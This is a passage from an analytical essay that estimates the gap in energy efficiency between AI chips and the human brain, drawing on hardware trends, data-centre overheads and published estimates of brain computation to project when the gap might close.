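
(The H100's FP32 speed follows from Epoch's ratio of about 15 between its FP16 and FP32 speeds, and the L40's power from dividing its speed by its efficiency. INT8 operations work on 8-bit integers, so strictly speaking they are not FLOP.)

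The L40, a chip aimed largely at graphics, is three times as efficient as the H100 at FP32. By that measure alone, the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, would wrongly appear to be a step backwards.

The H100 is 30 times more efficient in INT8 than in FP32. Moving from FP32 to TF32, a 19-bit Nvidia format that runs on the tensor cores, accounts for a factor of 7.5. Shorter numbers and specialised circuits both contribute to that factor, but their shares can't be determined from the specifications. The steps from TF32 to FP16 and from FP16 to INT8 each double the speed on the same tensor cores. These ratios are approximate because they are based on rated power, and the chip's actual power draw may differ between formats.

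The H100 is an extreme case. Across the chips in its sample, Epoch found that calculations ran on average about 5 times as fast in TF32 as in FP32, 8 times as fast in FP16, 13 times in INT8 and 18 times with 4-bit integers. At a three-year doubling time, ordinary progress would take nine years to produce an eightfold gain and about twelve and a half to produce an 18-fold gain.

These gains are real for work that tolerates low precision, as much of AI does, but they cannot continue indefinitely. Adding tensor cores gives a one-time gain, and precision can be reduced only so far. Nvidia's newest chips already compute with 4-bit numbers, which leaves two more halvings before each number is a single bit. If each halving doubled efficiency, the two together would provide about four years of growth at 40% a year.

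Gains at a fixed precision seem to come instead from the shrinking of transistors, which has been slower since Dennard scaling ended. In Epoch's sample, the number of transistors per chip doubled every 2.9 years and FP32 efficiency doubled every 3.0 years, while clock speeds showed no significant change. Chip area grew only slightly, and manufacturing equipment limits a single piece of silicon to 858 square millimetres. Koomey and Naffziger measured about the same pace of efficiency gains for ordinary processors after 2000. A forecast based on a rate that could plausibly continue would start from a doubling time near three years and add the remaining gains from lower precision separately.

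### The Green500 plateau

The Green500 uses Linpack, which runs in FP64, so its rankings don't reflect efficiency gains from shorter number formats. TOP500 reported that JEDI, a test system for Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, led the list in November 2024 at 72.73 billion FLOP/J. A year later, KAIROS led at 73.28 billion FLOP/J (TOP500, 2025). It still led in June 2026 (TOP500, 2026) and that November, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

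That is a rise of 0.75% in two years. At that rate, the record would take 184 years to double. If supercomputers had kept doubling their efficiency every 2.29 years, the rate Prieto and colleagues measured for 2008 to 2023, the record would now be about 133 billion FLOP/J.

Even KAIROS's 0.75% advantage over JEDI is probably not due to technical progress. Both machines have the same architecture, built around Nvidia's GH200, which pairs an ordinary processor with a GPU of the H100's generation. KAIROS is a third slower than JEDI, so its advantage is probably due to the same effect of size that explains the difference between Portage and El Capitan.

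Tenth place improved a little more, from 62.8 to 66.3 billion FLOP/J between November 2024 and November 2025. But in June 2026 eight of the ten leaders still used the GH200 or the H100, and the other two used AMD's MI300A. The gain between two larger machines, Frontier and El Capitan, was also small. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, uses the MI300A's predecessor and achieves 55 billion FLOP/J, based on the speed and power that Tom's Hardware lists. El Capitan, which uses the MI300A, achieves 61, so a generation of accelerators improved FP64 efficiency by about 11%.

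The Green500 is also awkward as a time series because it ranks only machines fast enough for the TOP500, and the entry threshold keeps rising. The French system Adastra 2 was third in November 2024 at 69.1 billion FLOP/J. That efficiency would have placed it fourth a year later, but by then it was no longer in the top ten, probably because its speed of 2.53 petaFLOP/s was too low to qualify. The threshold rose by 7.3% between June and November 2026, to 2.857 petaFLOP/s. Another rise of that size would remove KAIROS, which runs at 3.046 petaFLOP/s. Unless a more efficient machine joined the list, the record would then fall to 70.9 billion FLOP/J without any computer having become less efficient.

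### Why the ranking stalled

One explanation is that chipmakers have stopped designing for FP64. AI customers have little use for 64-bit arithmetic, and its circuits take up silicon that could hold many more low-precision units. *Nvidia's green500 dominance continues as France's Kairos super takes efficiency title* (2025) warned that regressions in FP64 performance put Nvidia's long-term position on the Green500 in doubt. The shift is visible in mixed-precision speedups, which were 24-fold for SoftBank's B200 system, CHIE-4, and 9.2-fold for El Capitan, which uses older chips, according to IT-Online.

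TOP500 thinks instead that the new hardware is going elsewhere. Only 27 systems were new in November 2026, the lowest number ever recorded "by a wide margin", according to TOP500. ITPro reports that TOP500 blames the AI boom, not slower technical progress, because the boom has made memory and other components hard to get for anyone but the largest cloud companies. The combined speed of all 500 machines grew by 4.4% in six months, while the AI computing capacity sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year.

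A shortage explains why there are so few newcomers, but it doesn't quite explain why the newcomers are no more efficient. The largest new system in November, South Korea's Hanggang, uses the same GH200 that put JEDI in first place two years earlier. Its builders may have been unable to get anything newer, or they may have preferred an older chip that is better at FP64. CHIE-4 is more informative. It has newer chips and a place on the TOP500, yet it was not among the ten most efficient machines in June 2026. (Its owners may not have submitted a power measurement, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive.)

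Both explanations are probably true, but chip design seems to matter more for the efficiency record. More plentiful hardware would bring more new machines without raising FP64 efficiency much, unless some manufacturer designed chips for FP64 again. The plateau is therefore very weak evidence about AI hardware. But a forecast that starts from El Capitan's or KAIROS's FP64 efficiency cannot assume Epoch's growth rate of 40% a year.

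### From a chip's peak to delivered work

Peak efficiency does not account for the time that arithmetic circuits sit idle in a data centre, or for the electricity used by equipment other than the chip.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real job achieves. Epoch AI cites 20 to 70% for training AI models and 5 to 20% for common supercomputing workloads. Utilisation depends on the size of the model, how programmers divide the work among chips, and the software. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* notes that a model designed for one generation of chips may not make full use of another, even on the same maker's platform.

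A data centre also uses power outside its AI chips. Epoch AI estimated how much a large AI data centre uses at peak operation. The other processors, storage and interconnect inside the servers raise the power to 1.53 times what the GPUs draw. Management computers and the switches between servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply multiply it by another 1.4. The total is 2.44 times what the GPUs draw, so the GPUs get about 41% of the electricity.

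Applied to the H100's FP16 peak, these factors give:

| Stage | Factor | Efficiency (billion FP16 FLOP/J) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip at peak | – | 1,414 |
| Chip at 20–70% utilisation | × 0.2 to 0.7 | 283–990 |
| Whole server | ÷ 1.53 | 185–647 |
| All computing equipment | ÷ 1.14 | 162–567 |
| Whole data centre | ÷ 1.4 | 116–405 |

Delivered efficiency is between a twelfth and just under a third of the figure for the bare chip. The low end is somewhat pessimistic, because a mostly idle chip draws less than its rated power. The overheads are also uncertain, because they come mostly from Nvidia's specifications for a later system, the GB200, and Epoch warns that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ twofold in efficiency. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, agrees that less than half of the power reaches the chips, but Ritchie, in *How much electricity does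 AI consume?*, gives 50 to 60% for the largest facilities. If 60% of the power reached the chips, the overhead factor would be 1.7 instead of 2.44, a difference of about half a doubling.

If utilisation and overheads stay constant, they affect the level of efficiency but not its growth rate. The level still matters to a forecast, because a factor of twelve is 3.6 doublings, or about seven years at a doubling every two years. The brain's 20 watts also power its memory and wiring, so a bare chip is not a fair comparison.

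The same overheads allow a rough check on recent growth. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and the largest sites are approaching a gigawatt of power. With overheads, each H100 would need 700 × 2.44 ≈ 1,700 watts, so a gigawatt could run about 585,000 of them. The newer site therefore gets about 2.6 times as much peak computing per watt as H100s would. Over roughly three years, that is a doubling every 2.2 years. If the gigawatt covers only the computing equipment, not cooling, the ratio falls to 1.8 and the doubling time rises to 3.4 years. The check rules out a Green500-style plateau in AI hardware, but it is too rough to show whether the doubling time is closer to two years or three.

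### Memory traffic

Utilisation may not stay constant, because memory is improving more slowly than arithmetic. Epoch AI found that the speed at which accelerators can read and write their main memory doubled about every four years, while their FP32 arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. The number of operations a chip must perform on each byte to stay fully utilised therefore doubles about every five years.

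That number is already high for the H100, which does 990 trillion FP16 operations a second and can move 3.3 trillion bytes, a ratio of 300 operations per byte. When a language model writes a reply for one user, the chip reads the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Each FP16 weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition. That is one operation per byte, so the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

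Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that the chip can use each weight many times after reading it. But each conversation also has its own stored context, which the chip must read separately. When conversations are long, reading these contexts can take more memory traffic than reading the weights, and serving more users no longer helps much. A chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same memory would then hardly be faster.

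### Where FLOP/s misleads

In November 2026 Epoch proposed a measure that takes this into account, the Inference Performance Index. (Inference means running a trained model.) Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes it as a comparison "beyond FLOP/s with memory and inter-chip communication". According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when models work as agents on long, multi-step tasks. Each request in the calculation has 262,000 tokens of context already stored and adds only about 1,000 new ones, so memory matters a great deal.

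On this index, one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, equals eight H200s, which are H100-generation chips with more memory. Its advantage in peak 8-bit speed is much smaller. The total agent capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while their total peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold.

Most of that growth is from more chips, so neither number measures efficiency. Their ratio is more useful because it shows that an average unit of peak speed could do about 1.8 times as much agent work in 2026 as in 2025. This improvement would not show up in a series based on FLOP/s. Much of it came from the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300. Epoch expects the next switch, to Nvidia's Vera Rubin, to improve each chip by a factor of only 2.2.

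The index is also a calculated estimate, and when Epoch tested it with a model called Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. The index counts work per chip, while a comparison with the brain needs work per joule. A GB300 draws more power than an H200, and if it drew twice as much, the eightfold gain per chip would be a fourfold gain per joule.

A newer benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, does measure work against power. It replays recorded sessions of AI agents writing software and counts how many agents per chip and per megawatt a system can run at once without falling below a set speed. Nvidia says its GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200.

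This is far more than Epoch's index would suggest, and the extra power a GB300 draws widens the gap. The workload partly explains the difference, because the benchmark's requests average about 27,000 tokens, a tenth of the context in Epoch's model. The speed requirement probably matters too. If the older system can barely reach the required speed, it can serve very few agents at that speed, which makes the ratio very large. Nvidia also chose the best case, as "up to" indicates, with one model and software tuned for its own hardware. The 20-fold figure is useful evidence that delivered work can improve much faster than FLOP/J, but it isn't a sound basis for a doubling time.

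### Choosing a series

A forecaster choosing among these figures should check the following:

- **Precision.** Use one format from start to finish. If the series changes format, divide out the gain and treat it as a one-off.
- **Boundary.** Decide whether the watts belong to a chip, a server or a whole data centre. Otus, a German supercomputer with H100s, delivers 68 billion FP64 FLOP/J on Linpack, about a twentieth of the H100's FP16 peak. Placed in the same series, those two numbers would look like four doublings of progress between machines that use the same chip.
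- **Peak or delivered.** Peak figures are easier to find and go back further. Convert them to delivered work with a stated utilisation before comparing them with a brain.
- **Power.** A speed alone is not enough. Nvidia's 50 petaFLOP/s of 4-bit computing for Vera Rubin cannot enter an efficiency series until it has a matching number of watts.
- **Population.** The best chip each year, the average chip and the average chip *sold* can all improve at different rates. Also check whether machines can drop out, as they do from the Green500.
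- **Period.** Progress comes in jumps between chip generations. Epoch's figure for AI performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Blackwell took over. A two-year window could show almost any rate, so the series should span several generations.
- **Workload.** FLOP/J is a reasonable measure when arithmetic limits the job. When memory does, as in long agent tasks, measure finished work per joule, and expect a short record.

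## Choosing a figure for the brain

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates of the computing power needed to do what a human brain does, ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. The highest is 53 doublings above the lowest, or more than a century of growth at two years per doubling. Much of this spread arises because the estimates measure different things. Simulating the chemistry inside every neuron would take billions of times more computing power than most estimates for matching a person's abilities.

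Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He sorted the estimates by method, consulted more than 30 experts, and arrived at a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, with about 10^15 as a central figure.

### Where the 20 watts comes from

The brain gets nearly all its energy by burning glucose with oxygen, so physiologists can calculate its power from the oxygen it takes out of the blood. At rest, 100 grams of brain uses roughly 3.5 millilitres of oxygen a minute, and each millilitre releases about 20 joules. For a brain of 1,500 grams:

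15 × 3.5 × 20 ÷ 60 ≈ 17.5 W

A cruder calculation gives much the same answer. An adult at rest uses 80 to 100 watts, and the brain accounts for about a fifth of that, or 16 to 20 watts, so the round figure of 20 watts is probably a little high. People's brains also differ, and Carlsmith cites weights from about one to two kilograms. This uncertainty has little effect on a forecast. If the true figure is 15 watts, the brain is a third more efficient than forecasters usually assume, and matching it would take another 0.4 doublings in computing efficiency, or ten months if each doubling takes two years.

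What the figure includes makes a bigger difference. The 20 watts covers the whole brain, not just its signalling. Carlsmith cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that signalling uses just over half the energy in the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer), with 28% going to keeping neurons ready to fire and 26% to firing them and restoring them afterwards.

But the 20 watts leaves out the heart and lungs, without which the brain would stop. If a data centre's power figure includes cooling, the brain's could reasonably include the rest of the body. That would raise the brain's figure about fivefold and shrink the efficiency gap by 2.3 doublings. Forecasters conventionally count only the power the brain itself uses.

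### Counting synapses and spikes

A neuron signals by sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, to its synapses, the junctions where it connects to other cells. At each synapse the spike pushes the receiving neuron's voltage up or down by an amount called the synaptic weight. The most common way of estimating the brain's computing is to count these events:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

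Carlsmith uses these inputs:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| **Result (FLOP/s)** | **10^13** | **10^17** |

Earlier authors mostly assumed faster firing. In 1989, Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 spikes a second and got 10^16 operations a second. In 1998, Nick Bostrom assumed 100 spikes a second, each carrying five bits, and got about 10^17. Carlsmith thinks 100 is too high because of the energy it would take. Lennie calculated that the energy available to cortical neurons can sustain an average of only 0.16 spikes a second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings may also exaggerate the average, since electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's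 primary visual cortex hardly ever fire.

The low value of one FLOP per spike corresponds to adding the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. No multiplication is needed because a spike either happens or doesn't. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, because studies of synapses and neurons find only a few bits of usable resolution.

The high value of 100 FLOP per spike allows for complications. The voltage change rises and decays over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates that reproducing it takes 40 FLOP per spike, plus at least 10 for learning. The rest is a margin for anything else the simple picture omits. Carlsmith admits that his low and high values are not principled choices. In 2005, Ray Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per spike to cover interactions between inputs, and reached a total of 10^19 calculations per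 second.

Many estimates use this method, but their agreement is weak evidence because they differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates they plug in, so an error in the method would affect them all. The method assumes, for example, that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

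### The cost of modelling a neuron

Counting synaptic events leaves out the neuron's own decision to fire. Neurons are thousands of times rarer than synapses, but a model may have to update each of them many times between spikes. For 10^11 neurons, the cost depends almost entirely on the model:

| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Steps per second | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit used in artificial neural networks | 1 | 100 | 10^13 |
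| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 | 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the cell's electrical currents | 120 | 10,000 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 2 × 10^7 | 1,000 | 2 × 10^21 |

Carlsmith takes the Hodgkin–Huxley figure as his upper value and suspects that it is already more than the brain's abilities require.

The last row is the best evidence for a much higher number. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. The networks needed seven layers with 128 channels each. When the researchers removed one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith discussed the result when it was an unpublished preprint, and the journal *Neuron* published it in 2021.

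Beniaguev's result still doesn't show that the brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s. His team was predicting the output of another simulation to the millisecond, and they noted that a much smaller network might do the same job. Carlsmith also points out that a system can be hard to predict without being able to do much useful computation. For example, predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't be used to run other computations.

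This complexity comes largely from dendrites, the branching fibres that receive a neuron's inputs. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the project, argued that their tree shape limits how much computation they can add. If a neuron sums 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and passes the result through a nonlinear function that takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each apply such a function to 100 inputs before the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total rises only about elevenfold.

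This is a good argument against huge computing requirements if the model already updates every input at every step. It is weaker when applied to Carlsmith's lower figures, which count only spikes, because a model that recalculated hundreds of branches every millisecond could need hundreds of times more computation than processing those spikes.

Carlsmith does not increase the range to account for learning or other kinds of signalling. The usual method of training an artificial network involves a backward pass that takes about as much computation as running the network, so learning might only double the total. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but each uses roughly 3% as much energy as a neuron. Some glia process information, but it would be odd if they did most of the brain's computing with so small a share of its energy.

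### Scaling up from a part

A different approach starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, chose the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement before it sends signals to the rest of the brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, knew what the same job cost in computer vision. Moravec reckoned that the retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points, and that a program needs about 100 instructions per detection:

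1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10^14 instructions per second for the whole of it.

This estimate needs no theory of how neurons work, but it needs a rule for scaling up. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls earlier scaling by the number of neurons and getting 10^13. It isn't obvious which rule is better. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 80% of the neurons but only 10% of the mass, so scaling by neurons gives it eight times the share that scaling by mass does.

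The retina may also do more than Moravec's programs did. Some recent artificial networks that predict the spikes of retinal neurons use at least 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. A million such cells would need 10^13 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times his figure for the retina. Multiplying that by his factor of 100,000 would give 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain. As with Beniaguev's neuron, this is the computation needed to imitate cells closely, and a program that uses less might process images just as well.

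Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made a similar comparison with modern AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He compared the computing needs of systems that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate text with the share of the brain that does similar work. According to the passages that Carlsmith and AI Impacts quote, every comparison favoured a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s, by factors of 10 to 1,000. Drexler concluded that such a machine exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity".

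Deciding what counts as comparable work is difficult. An image classifier only labels pictures, while the visual cortex also judges depth, follows movement and guides the hands, and neuroscientists don't know how much of its activity goes to recognition. If recognition takes only 1%, a comparison that assumes the whole visual cortex is doing recognition underestimates the brain's computing power a hundredfold. Carlsmith gives this approach less weight than counting synapses, but he treats estimates based on the visual cortex as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 isn't far too low.

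### Simulating a brain and matching its abilities

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked how much computing it would take to reproduce a brain's workings on a computer. The answer depends on how much detail the simulation includes. AI Impacts lists the three levels that participants in their workshop thought most plausible:

- **Spiking neural network:** which neurons connect, how strongly, and when they fire. 10^18 FLOP/s.
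- **Electrophysiology:** the electrical behaviour within each cell, including the currents across its membrane. 10^22 FLOP/s.
- **Metabolome:** the concentrations of chemicals inside cells as well. 10^25 FLOP/s.

The estimates in their full table range from 10^15 FLOP per second for a model of groups of neurons to 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules. Carlsmith calls them very rough and notes that the figure for a spiking network doesn't follow from the method used elsewhere in the table. That method would give 10^19, from 10^15 synapses, 10 FLOP per synapse per step and 1,000 steps a second.

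Simulating a system can take far more computation than the system itself performs. Carlsmith gives the example of Nvidia's V100, an AI chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors that switch up to 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle and conclude that matching it would take 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Similarly, when programmers simulated the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, transistor by transistor, their copy ran at a thousandth of the original's speed on a modern computer with a clock about a thousand times faster.

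Copying a particular person's brain may require as much computation as the 10^22 or 10^25 estimates, because nobody knows which details can be left out. A forecast about machines matching human abilities should not use these figures, because a machine that reasons or writes as well as a person only needs to produce the right outputs for each input, by any method that works.

A simulation can also fail because it has too little detail, and more computing power will not fix that. Researchers have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but in 2020 they still had no simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

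### What the energy supply allows

The Landauer limit turns the brain's power into a ceiling on the number of bits it can erase. At body temperature, about 310 K, the formula gives 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per bit, so 20 watts allows:

20 W ÷ (2.97 × 10^-21 J) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second

(Carlsmith quotes a higher result, 1.6 × 10^22, from a 2016 paper by Sandberg. Sandberg used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, which is less than half of what the formula gives.)

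Turning this into a limit on FLOP/s requires a further assumption, that every step in the brain worth a FLOP erases at least one bit. If so, the brain cannot do the work of more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. But some physical processes erase few bits and still take a lot of arithmetic to simulate. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, though he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed this limit.

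The metabolome simulation would need over 1,000 FLOP for every bit the brain can erase in the same time. Most of that arithmetic would presumably describe chemistry that doesn't affect what the brain computes.

The actual number should be far below the ceiling. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Dividing the ceiling by those factors gives roughly 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^16 bits a second.

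Merkle used energy in another way. A spike costs energy for every millimetre it travels, about 5 × 10^-15 joules by his estimate, and he reckoned that it passes about one synapse per millimetre. He allowed 10 watts for signalling:

10 W ÷ (5 × 10^-15 J) = 2 × 10^15 synaptic events per second

That is a fifth of what he got by counting synapses and spikes, and twice the top of Carlsmith's range for the number of events. It is a useful check because it requires no synapse count or measured firing rate.

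### Measuring communication

Large computers often spend more effort on moving data than on arithmetic, and the same may be true of brains. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compares the two by traversed edges per second (TEPS). The computer benchmark of that name measures how fast a machine can follow the connections in a huge random network. For a brain, AI Impacts counts each spike arriving at a synapse as one traversed edge:

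(1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) ≈ 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The best supercomputer score in November 2014 was 2.3 × 10^13, just inside this range. The comparison assumes that a spike carries about as much information as one step in the benchmark and ignores communication within neurons.

AI Impacts also converts its TEPS estimate to FLOP/s. Eight supercomputers performed about 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, and a brain with the same ratio would perform 0.9 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s. This FLOP/s figure is much less convincing than the TEPS figure. It assumes that each synaptic event is equivalent to about 530 FLOP because that was the ratio in those eight machines. If engineers built computers with twice the arithmetic capacity and the same communication capacity, the estimate for the brain would double. AI Impacts says it hasn't investigated how similar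 the ratio in brains is likely to be.

### The objection that brains do not perform FLOP

The human brain can perform "the equivalent of an exaflop" on 20 watts, according to *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, an article from the US standards institute NIST. When a reader asked what "equivalent" meant and how anyone had measured it, its author, Advait Madhavan, referred to estimates collected by Sandberg and Bostrom. He gave their range as 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s and called them back-of-the-envelope calculations. An exaFLOP/s is the top of that range, so the popular claim overstates its source.

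A commenter on AI Impacts' page goes further and calls any such figure meaningless, because neurons don't add and multiply floating-point numbers and have no fixed precision or clock. The commenter adds that simulating a few large molecules in water in real time would take a powerful computer, yet the molecules do less useful computing than a Z80, a simple processor that a cheap modern chip can emulate perfectly.

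This is a sound objection to treating FLOP/s as something the brain has, like its weight. But Carlsmith's estimate doesn't depend on the brain doing anything like a FLOP. He asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software. He compares this to asking about a steel bridge. It makes no sense to ask how many bricks the bridge is "equivalent" to, but an engineer can work out how many would be enough to build a brick bridge across the same river, though a better design might need fewer.

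The efficiency gap therefore depends partly on software. The brain's "operations per joule" is the number of operations per second that would be enough to replace it, divided by 20 watts. If programmers found a method that needed a tenth of the computing, that figure would fall tenfold with no change in the brain itself.

### How far to trust 10^15

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 10^21. He doesn't claim that 10^15 is the minimum or that a computer with that speed would be intelligent. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures, and that neuroscientists have no consensus.

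Carlsmith's range could also be too high. Neurons are noisy, and the brain may use many of them to represent something that a computer could store as one number. One study he cites found that about ten variables could describe the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons. He says he would look into this first if he had more time.

Research since 2020 has given some support to simple models. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the entire brain of a fruit fly, more than 120,000 neurons, using a map of its connections and a very basic model of each cell. When they activated the neurons that sense sugar, the simulation correctly predicted other neurons that respond to taste and are needed for the fly to start feeding. This gives some support to low estimates, but it covers a few reflexes in an insect and provides little evidence about learning or the human cortex.

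In 2025 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information a second, even in skilled typists and game players. This low rate doesn't show that the brain computes little, because a short answer can take a lot of computation to produce. Carlsmith gives the example of a number about 800 bits long that took roughly 900 years of processor time to split into its two prime factors.

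The table divides each estimate by 20 watts, to give the operations per joule that a forecast needs.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, scaled by volume (Moravec) | 10^14 | 5 × 10^12 |
| Narrow AI tasks (Drexler) | below 10^15 | below 5 × 10^13 |
| Synapses and spikes (Carlsmith) | 10^13–10^17 | 5 × 10^11–5 × 10^15 |
| Communication, converted to FLOP (AI Impacts) | 0.9–34 × 10^16 | 0.45–17 × 10^15 |
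| Simulation, spiking network (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^18 | 5 × 10^16 |
| Simulation, electrophysiology (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^22 | 5 × 10^20 |
| Simulation, metabolome (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^25 | 5 × 10^23 |
| Landauer ceiling (bit erasures) | 7 × 10^21 | 3.4 × 10^20 |

A reasonable central figure for matching human abilities is 10^15 FLOP/s, or 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J. A forecaster should repeat the calculation with 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, which moves the result by 6.6 doublings either way.

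Carlsmith assumes 8-bit operations and that memory and communication never slow the arithmetic. The comparable figure for a machine is therefore the 8-bit speed it delivers in practice, not its FP64 score or its peak speed.

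## Calculating the gap and projecting when it closes

If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain, the most efficient AI chip of 2026 would have to become about seven times as efficient to reach that speed on 20 watts. At recent rates of progress, that would take six or seven years for the bare chip and nine to thirteen for a working data centre. If the brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s, the chip alone would take about 20 years. Computers can already reach both speeds without the 20-watt limit, because builders can add chips and power.

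### Starting from the H100

On 20 watts, the central figure for the brain is 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J, and Epoch AI puts the H100 at 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J in FP16. The gap between them is:

5 × 10^13 ÷ (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 36

log₂(36) ≈ 5.2 doublings

The table repeats this calculation for four brain figures and three doubling times. The first doubling time, 1.57 years, is Koomey's average for 1946 to 2009. The second, 2.06 years, is equivalent to Epoch's growth rate of 40% a year. The third, 2.6 years, is the doubling time Koomey found for the years after 2000.

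| Brain (FLOP/s) | Brain (FLOP/J) | Gap to the H100 | Years at 1.57 | Years at 2.06 | Years at 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | chip 2.8 times ahead | passed | passed | passed |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 36 | 8.1 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 3,600 | 18.5 | 24.3 | 30.7 |
| 10^18 | 5 × 10^16 | 36,000 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 39.3 |

Counting from 2023, the central figure implies that chips would match the brain between 2031 and 2036. With a figure of 10^13, chips would have overtaken the brain around 2020, and any remaining shortfall in machines' abilities would have come from software, memory or training.

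The projections in the last two rows may never come true for conventional silicon. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the ceiling at about 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, slightly below the efficiency needed to match a brain that performs 10^17 FLOP/s.

### The most efficient chip of 2026

Which chip is most efficient depends on the numerical precision. The table lists each chip's peak speed divided by its power. The speeds are for dense matrices wherever the maker distinguishes dense from sparse.

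| Chip | Power (W) | 16-bit (trillion operations/J) | 8-bit (trillion operations/J) | 4-bit (trillion operations/J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 700 | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| Amazon Trainium 3 | 700 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Google TPU v7 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 4.6 | – |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 750 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 13.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2,300 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

The speeds of the Microsoft, Amazon and Google chips come from a Microsoft comparison in heise's *Microsoft Azure*. It estimates Maia's power at 880 watts, but Microsoft promises 750 in *Maia 200*. At 880 watts, the 8-bit figure would fall to 5.8.

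Rubin's speeds are from Nvidia, and its power is from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, which describes an increase from 1,800 watts to 2,300. The speeds and power may describe different versions of the chip, since the reported one has faster memory than the one on Nvidia's page. If the listed speeds go with 1,800 watts, Rubin reaches 9.7 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, and every date below would be about nine months earlier, assuming efficiency grows 40% a year.

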